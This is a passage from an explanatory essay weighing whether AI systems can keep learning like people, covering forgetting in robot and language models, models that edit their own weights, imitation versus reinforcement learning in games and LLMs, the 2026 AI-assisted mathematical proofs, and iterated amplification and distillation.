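Results for large pretrained robot models don't yet agree. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that such models retain knowledge of earlier tasks even when their performance drops. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting after plain fine-tuning on a sequence of real-world tasks, worse than earlier studies had seen in simulation. Both findings could be right, because a robot that misses a cup by a centimetre fails the task but may still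 retain nearly all the knowledge the task requires. A little replay could then be enough to restore the skill.

Stored demonstrations take up space, and a company may not be allowed to keep them. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) describes a robot model that keeps only the written instructions for its old tasks and generates new demonstrations to replace the missing ones. Like the language model that answers old questions again, it risks training on errors in the material it generates.

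The demonstrator can be another machine learning system. In *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026), a separate teacher learns each new task by trial and error in the environment, and a single student network then imitates the teachers one after another. If this arrangement scales, a continual learner could use imitation to retain skills without depending on it to discover them.

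### Models that write their own updates

In all these experiments, people chose the training data and ran the training. Some newer methods hand part of that work to the model.

Test-time training updates a model's weights just before it answers. The software turns the input, or similar texts from a database, into a small prediction exercise (for example, filling in a hidden part of the input) and runs a few steps of gradient descent. It usually discards the changes afterwards. The new information comes from the input or the database.

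SEAL (self-adapting language models) is meant to make more lasting changes. The model reads a passage, writes training examples based on it, such as restatements and implications, and is then trained on them by gradient descent. An outer RL loop rewards the model for writing examples that later let it answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The model gets the facts from the passage, and learns from its score on the questions how to write useful study material. This somewhat resembles the critic's proposal that a model should write explanations suited to itself, except that SEAL uses the explanations to update the weights.

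Doc-to-LoRA adds knowledge to a model without running gradient descent at the time of use. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that modifies a frozen model. Developers train a second network in advance to read a document and output a LoRA that lets the model answer as if the document were in its context window. All the new knowledge comes from the document.

These methods store material in the weights, where Byrnes thinks it has to be for a model to use it fluently. But a model can store a fact in its weights without understanding it. To test for understanding, researchers would need something like Byrnes's linear algebra experiment.

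Of these experiments, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) gives the model the most control. Qwen3.5 27B received its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session in which it could read and change its own weights. The software blocked gradient descent, so the model had to work out every change itself. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it once on practice problems the model couldn't see.

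The model withdrew in five of the first eight such sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. Smaller models in the same family failed, as the one with 2 billion weights made no edit and those with 4 and 9 billion damaged themselves by adding random noise to their weights.

The winning edit simply added 0.5 to one setting in each of the network's linear-attention layers. The setting helps control how quickly the layer's running memory fades. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit. The unedited model often got stuck near the end of a problem, and once repeated the same sentence 549 times. In an earlier session with a shorter token limit, 80.5% of its practice answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The edit seems to have let the model finish reasoning it could already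 do, so the gain shows skill at self-diagnosis more than new mathematical ability.

The improvements didn't build on one another because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. An edited model could in principle run the next session on itself, but the eight sessions did not test that.

### Where the new knowledge came from

Byrnes claims that a closed system of language models can't teach itself useful new concepts. How far each of these methods tests that claim depends on where its information comes from.

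| Method | Source of what was new |
|---|---|
| RL on questions with known answers | A grader that scored the model's attempts |
| Continual imitation in robots | Human demonstrators, or teachers that had practised the task |
| On-policy replay | Labelled answers for new tasks; the model's own answers only preserved old ones |
| SDFT | Demonstrations |
| SDPO | Feedback and correct solutions |
| Test-time training | The current input or similar texts |
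| SEAL | A passage, with questions to grade the model's study material |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A document |
| Weight edits by the 27B model | Graded answers to practice problems |

These results don't refute the claim, because none of the systems was closed, or confirm it, because none of the researchers gave a model the time and freedom to look for new concepts. They do weaken the idea that the weights are the bottleneck, since models can now absorb a document or a sequence of five to eight tasks and lose only a few points elsewhere. A system that found a good idea would have several ways to store it, though nobody has shown that any of them keeps working over thousands of updates.

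Finding the idea is harder. RL forgets less because it strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, but this same property may make new ideas difficult to find. If the model would give the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and training samples five attempts per question, the right answer has about a 0.5% chance of appearing. A new concept may be far less likely than that. Imitating an expert who already has the concept would put it in the training data immediately, at a greater risk of forgetting, but a closed system has no such expert.

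This limits each update, but not necessarily a long series of them. Strengthening one slightly unusual answer makes others more likely, and AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in this way, using the rules of the game to determine who had won. Byrnes expects errors to compound when a system has only its own judgment to rely on. The collapse of the model with the drifting teacher is a small example of this, even though that model still received outside feedback. The self-chosen replay answers caused no such collapse, but there the model only had to recognise things it could already do well. In these experiments, the model never had to judge without outside help whether an unfamiliar idea was worth keeping.

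## Evidence from game-playing systems and deployed language models

Imitation and self-play are easiest to compare in games, because ratings measure a player's strength and researchers can train the same network both ways. The main comparisons are several years old. In nearly all of them, the system copies players that have already learned the game, so the results show what it can pick up from a player's skill at one point in time and give only indirect evidence of whether it could keep learning.

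### Go and StarCraft before and after reinforcement learning

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, by self-play alone. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. The imitation network correctly predicted 60.4% of human moves in games it hadn't seen, more than AlphaGo Zero did. But when both played using tree search, AlphaGo Zero, which had started with random moves, beat the imitation network after less than 24 hours of training.

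A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training. When it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Search during play added more than 2,000 points, so a test of continual learning has to hold the amount of computation used at test time fixed.

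AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how much imitation and reinforcement learning each contributed to one system. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. This network was better than 84% of ranked players, about what one would expect from a decent copy of that group. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself, AlphaStar was better than 99.8%.

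AlphaStar still relied heavily on imitation. StarCraft offers so many possible actions that random play almost never finds a sensible strategy, and RL without human data did far worse. Vinyals and colleagues also penalised AlphaStar during RL for straying too far from human play. RL produced nearly all of the improvement beyond the demonstrators, but it began from a starting point that it couldn't easily have found without imitation.

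Neither experiment tests Byrnes's claim directly. The Go copy's training data didn't show a learner improving, so there was no reason to expect the copy to improve. The experiments do show that copying the play of good players leaves out most of what a learning process would go on to find, even when the network has ample capacity for it.

### Copying a chess engine

A system trained by imitation can become very strong if its teacher is strong enough. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move, which produced about 15 billion training examples. A transformer with 270 million weights learned to predict these evaluations and played the move with the highest predicted value.

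The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people online, which is grandmaster level. Its teacher, Stockfish, finds good moves by searching, and the transformer got much of the same benefit from a single forward pass. In matches between programs, however, the transformer was rated about 2,300 and Stockfish about 2,700. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points lower is expected to score about 9% of the available points. Larger networks came closer to Stockfish, but none matched it.

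The transformer receives only the current position as input. Its earlier games can't affect its next move, so it can't improve by playing more games.

### Beating weak teachers by averaging out their errors

In some cases a pure imitator outperforms everyone it copied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this *Transcendence*. They trained transformers on records of online chess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. With the limit at 1,000 or 1,300, the models played at a rating of around 1,500.

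The trick is in how the model picks its moves. Suppose that in some position, 40% of the players find the right move, and the others split evenly among three different blunders, 20% each. A faithful copy finds the right move 40% of the time. But one can sharpen its probabilities with a setting called the temperature, τ:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5 the right move gets a probability of 57%, and at τ = 0.1 it gets 99.7%. Lowering τ in effect takes a vote among the model's teachers, which cancels mistakes they don't share.

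If half the players fall for the same trap and only 30% avoid it, a model trained on their games will fall for it every time at a low temperature. The method therefore needs players who make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found no such gain for a model trained on players rated up to 1,500, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

The 500-point gain is large enough that a player rated 1,000 would expect to take only about 5% of the points from the copy, but the gain happens only once. Training a second copy on the first one's sharpened games would leave almost nothing to average, because the first copy already plays the most popular move nearly every time. AlphaZero's loop can repeat because each search examines new positions and the rules of the game determine who won. Byrnes's test with shortened histories would have to rule out a one-off gain like this.

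### How much RL adds to a language model

Language models have no equally clean comparison. The closest thing is to measure the same model before and after RL.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, which suggests that RL contributed a lot. DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving a smaller model with 32 billion weights. RL alone brought it to 47.0% on AIME, while imitating solutions from the finished DeepSeek-R1 brought it to 72.6%. Imitation worked better for the small model, but the teacher it imitated had acquired the skill through RL. Whether today's models are "mainly" imitators therefore depends partly on how one counts such cases.

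Yue and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They asked whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve, more reliably, those it could already solve sometimes. To tell the two apart, they used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a given problem, then for that problem

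$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical set of ten problems, the base model (the model before RL) solves each with probability 0.05. After RL, the model solves each of seven problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when allowed few attempts, but the base models solved more when allowed many. A user who wants one answer should therefore prefer the RL model, even though the base model can solve more of the problems. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the RL models produced, and the range of solvable problems often narrowed as RL training continued. Six popular RL algorithms gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger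 teacher, by contrast, did extend the range.

The measure can count a lucky guess as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound argument for most of those problems, so luck doesn't explain the whole pattern.

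In the main reply, *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia argued that earlier studies had stopped RL too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference point used to keep the model from drifting too far during RL. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded nearly every time on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given.

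These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. *ProRL* found the clearest expansion on tasks where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics benchmarks where the model was already good, the range narrowed, as Yue and colleagues had reported. *ProRL*'s starting model had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Yue and credits a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that each prepares the model for the next. To see why the order could matter, suppose a solution has three stages and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It gets all three right once in 1,000 attempts, so RL rarely has a success to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate at one stage to 90%, the model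 produces the whole solution about once in 111 attempts. Raising a second stage to 90% increases that to about once in 12.

Asking whether a solution was "already in" the base model also has a conceptual problem, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero and would produce any proof with enough attempts. A solution with a probability of one in a trillion would need about 700 billion attempts for an even chance of appearing, so in any practical sense the model can't find it. Similarly, AlphaZero's first random network could have produced its final play through random moves. The finding of Yue and colleagues concerns what turns up in hundreds of attempts, so it is evidence about the RL methods of early 2025 but doesn't establish a limit on RL in general.

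Byrnes's view is compatible with either side of this dispute. If Yue and colleagues are right, models get most of their abilities from imitation, which supports his description of them. If *ProRL* is right, RL can take models beyond their demonstrators, but it does so by changing the weights, as Byrnes says a learner must. In both cases, developers freeze the model after this training.

### How products gain skill after release

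Companies have several ways of making a deployed model more useful without waiting for it to learn like a person.

The simplest is a file of notes. Programming agents such as Claude Code start each session by reading a text file where the user or the agent has recorded facts about the project and instructions for working on it. Agents can also open skill files, which describe procedures, when a task requires them. Both kinds of file last until someone deletes them, and people can read and correct them. Retrieval is used for collections of documents or past conversations that are too large for the context window. Software searches the collection for passages related to the current request and adds them to the context.

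Neither method changes the weights. Both can also go wrong, since a mistaken note can keep misleading the agent in session after session.

A few companies go further and train on live use. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, described in September 2025 how it does this for Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. In its example of a reward, a suggestion that the programmer accepts earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

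$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to speak up only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted 28% more of those they saw. The data have to be on-policy, so the company releases a new version, collects reactions to it and trains again, in a cycle of about two hours. It has since applied RL to live data from Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, with updates as often as every five hours.

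This is the closest thing in wide use to a model that learns on the job, and its weights do change. But it needs a huge number of small reactions from different people, and from them it learns to predict when users will welcome suggestions it can already make. A human programmer learns far more from each experience and needs far fewer of them. The method also works only where users let the company train on what they do, which many businesses won't allow.

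Most of the improvement users notice comes when a company replaces a model with a new one trained on newer and better data, and these gains can be very quick. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that in early September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. On November 9, Anthropic researchers announced that they could do the same work in 30 hours, an improvement that did not require any agent to remember its experiences from September.

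Such a series of models is a continual learner if the company counts as part of the system, because each generation can train on what people and earlier models have discovered. Byrnes's sealed data centre excludes this by design. Whether the exclusion matters in practice depends on how much of the data selection and training people still do.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in research mathematics, a field where frozen models might seem unlikely to succeed because people need years of study to contribute anything.

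On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed every step. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. In papers dated December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional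 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that the main result has a Lean proof.

How long the systems worked matters more here than how famous the problems were. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smoothly flowing fluids can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system proved they can. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that the agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and that the Lean version took another 17. In October, OpenAI released 706 further results at once. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that computes longer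 before answering.

A person who spent three hours on a problem would rely almost entirely on what they already knew, and the same seems to be true of these models. OpenAI's October announcement describes the computing budget and includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model or mention any weight updates during the work. As far as outsiders can tell, the weights stayed frozen and the systems kept their intermediate results as text.

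The Riemann proof took longer, and a person was involved throughout. The timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) runs from October 6 to November 16, just under six weeks. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and found the right place to try them. After that, he writes in a statement quoted in the article, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz calls the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The pair included one continual learner, Alpöge, who had spent years on the subject and kept learning from week to week.

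The Navier–Stokes case has a different complication, which is that OpenAI's model may have trained on drafts by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and had put their drafts into it. According to Willison, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any access to the pair's private data but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. There is no evidence that their drafts contributed to the proof, but outsiders have no way to check. If the drafts did contribute, part of the result would be ordinary imitation.

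### New concepts or new combinations?

Byrnes can explain any of these successes as a model recombining familiar ideas. The more interesting question is whether the proofs contain concepts that nobody had before.

In March 2026, before any of this happened, the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel why people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis. Williams quotes him as "pretty sure" that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody had linked. A new type of mathematics would be a new concept in Byrnes's sense, while a new connection might be a new combination, though finding it could be just as hard.

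Alpöge's description fits the second better, with some signs of the first. The proof of a related problem, solved long ago, uses multiplicity, the number of times a root of an equation repeats. That tool doesn't exist for whole numbers, so one step of the new proof instead chains together a huge number of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Theta lifts are standard, but using a chain of them as a substitute for multiplicity seems to be new. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing the chain's length, which he expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

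Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI result of October 6 on Stepanov determinants, and he calls the final argument a descendant of Stepanov's method. If one of the two ideas in the toy setting came from that result, a model had built on an idea that another company's model had produced weeks before. That would be a short chain of new ideas resting on earlier new ones, passed on through published text and a human reader rather than weight updates. But Alpöge also says the ideas in the toy setting were simple and belonged to Fourier analysis, a subject every model handles well. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment instead concerns ideas that a model can't express in terms of what it has already learned.

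Nobody can yet tell from reading the proof whether it contains new concepts or recombines known techniques. Romero reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?", which he considers the object of mathematics. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, thought it could rank among the greatest results in the subject once people understand it properly. Williams notes that its length and rough state make it impossible to say so far whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. If mathematicians eventually extract a few definitions from it and start using them, that will be good evidence of new concepts, but if it turns out to be known techniques applied at inhuman length, it will look more like recombination.

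Elliptic curves are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and a curve's rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions one needs to generate all the others. Curves of high rank are very hard to find. The record stood at 28 for eighteen years before Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised it to 29 in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI then set rank 30 as a challenge for AI. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* describes the hope that an AI would need "a useful new idea" to succeed.

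Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found a curve of rank at least 30 and then, by August 23, one of rank at least 31. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, says that beating the record took days. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, posted a curve of rank at least 32 by Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. But the new idea that Epoch AI had hoped for wasn't needed. Quanta Magazine reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that the AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. A problem can stay unsolved for years because it requires a new concept or because nobody has searched carefully enough, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

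The Yang–Mills result suggests something similar. OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined theory, and a committee of five experts examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that the construction rests on earlier work that OpenAI hadn't properly credited, but they don't say how much of the construction was new. The first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

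Douglas and colleagues note that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but people had to decide whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. This distinction bears on closed systems. A proof checker will accept a correct theorem even if its definitions are badly chosen. Choosing good definitions is a large part of forming concepts, and in this case the experts did some of it.

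### Why these results don't settle the argument

Frontier developers rely heavily on RL with verifiable rewards as well as imitation, so the models behind the 2026 results aren't the pure imitators of Byrnes's thought experiments. Mathematics suits this kind of RL unusually well because a Lean proof either passes or fails, however strange its argument. According to Quanta Magazine, AI systems became good at translating ordinary mathematics into Lean only in the summer of 2026, which lets them check their own work. About a third of OpenAI's October results came with formal proofs.

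The successes therefore can't show that imitation alone is enough. Imitation gave the models broader knowledge of mathematics than any person has, RL probably trained them to use it over long chains of reasoning, and checkers caught errors that would otherwise have compounded. The companies haven't published an experiment that separates these contributions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", but Williams suggests that the ability might not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and programming.

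The proofs also weaken any argument that language models will soon hit a ceiling because frozen models can't learn like people. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Many people would have said such a problem requires a lifetime of accumulated insight, but a model that apparently never updated its weights on the job did much of the work in six weeks. Byrnes expressly warned against inferring a ceiling from the limits of frozen models, so the proofs don't refute him.

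They do give his explanation more to account for. He was explaining eight-hour programming tasks when he compared a language model to someone who had spent a century reading code, and the same explanation now has to cover the Riemann hypothesis. It may well be right, since existing ideas could lead to an enormous amount of undiscovered mathematics, and people have had time to explore only a little of it. But if recombination can go this far, then an inability to form new concepts, if models have it, would limit them much later than most readers of the essay probably assumed.

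Mathematics may offer a partial answer to Byrnes's point that a closed system can't identify which of its ideas are worth keeping. A good definition shortens later proofs or makes new ones possible, and a program can measure both. A system could propose definitions, keep those that help it prove more theorems, and train on the results. People would still have to ask whether the theorems were interesting, as the Yang–Mills committee did. In subjects without a proof checker, the system would first need another way to detect its errors.

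The companies could test some of this with models they already have. They could give the same open problems to a model before and after RL, with and without access to Lean, and report how many attempts each version needs. To test continual learning, they could give a frozen model a long series of problems whose solutions depend on one another, let it keep its notes, and compare it with a copy that starts each problem without them. If the benefit of the notes kept growing through the series, that would be evidence of the kind of accumulation Byrnes doubts. A benefit that levelled off after the first few problems would support his account, even if the individual proofs were impressive.

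## What this implies for iterated amplification and distillation

Some AI safety researchers want to build very capable AI by imitation because they expect a system that copies people to be safer than one that pursues a reward. Paul Christiano proposed the best-known plan of this kind, iterated amplification and distillation (IDA). IDA alternates between making a system stronger by giving it time, copies of itself and tools (amplification) and training a faster model to match the result (distillation). If a copy of a person can't keep learning as the person does, IDA may lose this essential ability the first time it makes a copy.

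### Putting a person where AlphaZero has a search

Christiano's 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* uses AlphaGo Zero as a working example of iterated amplification and distillation. A 1,600-step tree search amplifies the network, and training distils the search's choices back into the network.

Search works in Go because a program knows the rules and can tell who won. Nothing similar exists for a task like comparing two designs for a city's transit system, so Christiano replaces the search with a person who has AI helpers:

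1. A person teaches a first model to do simple tasks, such as those of a personal assistant, by demonstration.
2. The person takes on a harder task with many copies of the model. They split it into parts, give each part to a copy and combine the results.
3. A new model trains to produce the combined result directly.
4. The new model replaces the old copies, and the process returns to step 2.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(*M*) for a person answering questions with access to a model *M*. In the purest version, imitative amplification, each model trains to imitate the amplified version of the one before:

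$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$$

One commenter calculated the size of the team each model would imitate, assuming the starting model is useless and the person always consults two copies of the current model. The first trained model imitates one person, the next imitates a team of three, and the one after that a team of seven. After *n* rounds the team has 2ⁿ − 1 members, so ten rounds give 1,023.

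### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the idea by training a transformer on five puzzles. A short program stood in for the person and split up the questions.

| Puzzle | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an item through up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle | Ask about half the repeats, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
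| Find the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of linked points | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill one blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |

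To find where an item lands after eight shuffles, the program uses the model to find where it lands after four, then where an item in that position would land after four more. At first the model answers at random, so the program can only answer questions that don't require the model, such as those about two or three shuffles. Once the model has learned to copy those answers, the program can use it to answer questions about four shuffles, then about more. A second network learns to predict how the program would split a question, which keeps the number of calls to the program low.

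The model learned all five puzzles nearly as fast as one that trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of those answers, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table, but about twice as much computation per question. The model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it copied, but it still progressed to harder questions.

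These results show that the loop can be stable, but they provide little evidence about open-ended learning, because the program already contained the right way to split every question. It also received correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, so the learned answers could not drift far from the facts. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

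### What a round has to gain

A simple illustration shows what the loop needs. Suppose amplification multiplies a system's ability by *a*, and distillation keeps a fraction *r* of the result. Each round then multiplies ability by *a* × *r*, and the system improves only if

$$a \times r > 1$$

With *a* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.8, ability grows by 20% a round and is about six times as high after ten rounds. If *r* falls to 0.6, ability shrinks by 10% a round and is about a third of its starting level after ten rounds. Christiano and colleagues say that teamwork needn't be efficient and that a team only 10% better than one copy would still provide a useful training signal. In this illustration, that signal is useful only if distillation keeps at least 91% of the team's ability.

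*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) lets us estimate both factors for expert iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero. It tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A network was first trained to imitate a plain tree search on 400,000 positions. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so distillation lost essentially nothing. When the network was then used to guide the search, the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. If we measure ability by the odds of winning, *a* was about 32. The guidance made the search half as fast, but doubling the plain search would have won only 56% of games against the original.

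After many more rounds, networks from late in training comfortably beat the searches used to train earlier ones. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both searched for the same number of steps. It still won 55.6% when MoHex had more than six times as much search time.

Byrnes objects that one number can't describe what distillation preserves. He told Wyeth that the first time a plan replaces people with imitations of them, it takes "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities". The copy may match the person on every test they take that day, but it won't improve over the next year as the person will.

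Suppose a person starts a new subject with 10 points of skill and gains 5 a month. After two years, they have 130, while a perfect snapshot taken on the first day still has 10. So *r* is 1 for present skill but 0 for the rate of learning, and no value of *a* can make up for that because *a* times *r* is still 0.

The illustration also shows a gap in the objection. If a team of snapshots were three times as good at the subject as one snapshot, and distillation lost nothing, three rounds would raise the skill from 10 to 270 even though no member of any team had learned anything. Byrnes therefore also has to assume that *a* falls to about 1 once the copies have done all they can by combining what they already know. That seems plausible for a subject that requires new concepts, but it is a claim about amplification and doesn't follow from facts about imitation learning alone.

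A real person also stays involved and keeps learning, but this helps only to a limited extent because the plan is to use that person as little as possible. In the 2018 design, the network that predicts the person's decisions makes most of them in the person's place.

### Replacing years of learning with short tasks

The usual reply to the premise about *a* is the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that a group can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small parts that people can each solve without knowing the whole problem. Short tasks suit imitation because researchers can collect thousands of ten-minute recordings of what people do, but hardly any that cover ten years.

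In a forum discussion of IDA, one participant described each round as doubling the time a person has to think, so one day becomes 8,192 days, or about 22 years, after 13 rounds. But a person who spends 22 years on a subject changes a great deal, while the tree of helpers consists of people on their first day who pass each other notes. Another participant imagined such a tree of people with average mathematical ability, each working for an hour, and said it would be surprising if they proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

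The non-profit Ought ran experiments on this with human volunteers. Ought's *2018-12-31 progress update* (2018) describes two web apps: Mosaic, for splitting questions into trees of smaller ones, and Relay, for finding out how people divide up work without that structure.

Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes 103 programmers using Relay to work on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed their code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

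The longest chain had 41 people and failed because of a mistake in a single line of code, which nobody found in their ten-minute turn. One participant recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading ten pages of notes. Turns went better when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The low success rate is weak evidence about the method because the players had little practice, most of the puzzles had too few turns, and Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. But the failures do show that the method is difficult because somebody has to understand the problem well enough to write the next step, and in a hard subject that understanding may be most of the work.

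Checking answers in small pieces was also difficult. In a later experiment, participants judged separate steps of an argument about a text. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reports that this exposed some false claims, but that participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Machines had some success on easier material. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* describes toy arithmetic tasks that the language model GPT-3 could do only when the researchers split them up.

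Current models are far better at this kind of teamwork than either GPT-3 or the volunteers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which a group of agents produced, suggests that *a* can be very large in mathematics. But those agents already knew the subject, and they could read far more of each other's work than strict factored cognition allows. Nobody has given a team of frozen models a problem that requires many new concepts that build on one another, and checked whether the team gets further than a single model with the same total computing time.

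### Distilling with a reward

Distillation can use methods other than imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would use the amplified system to learn a reward, then train the model to maximise it. *An overview of 11 proposals* includes an approval-based version, in which the amplified system judges the model's answers. Training by approval can make *r* greater than 1, since the model may find an answer that the person and their helpers recognise as better than their own.

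Iterated amplification and distillation answers the complaint that a copy can't surpass its teacher, but it doesn't give the model a way to learn while its weights are frozen. Byrnes's broader claim about meta-learning therefore still applies between rounds.

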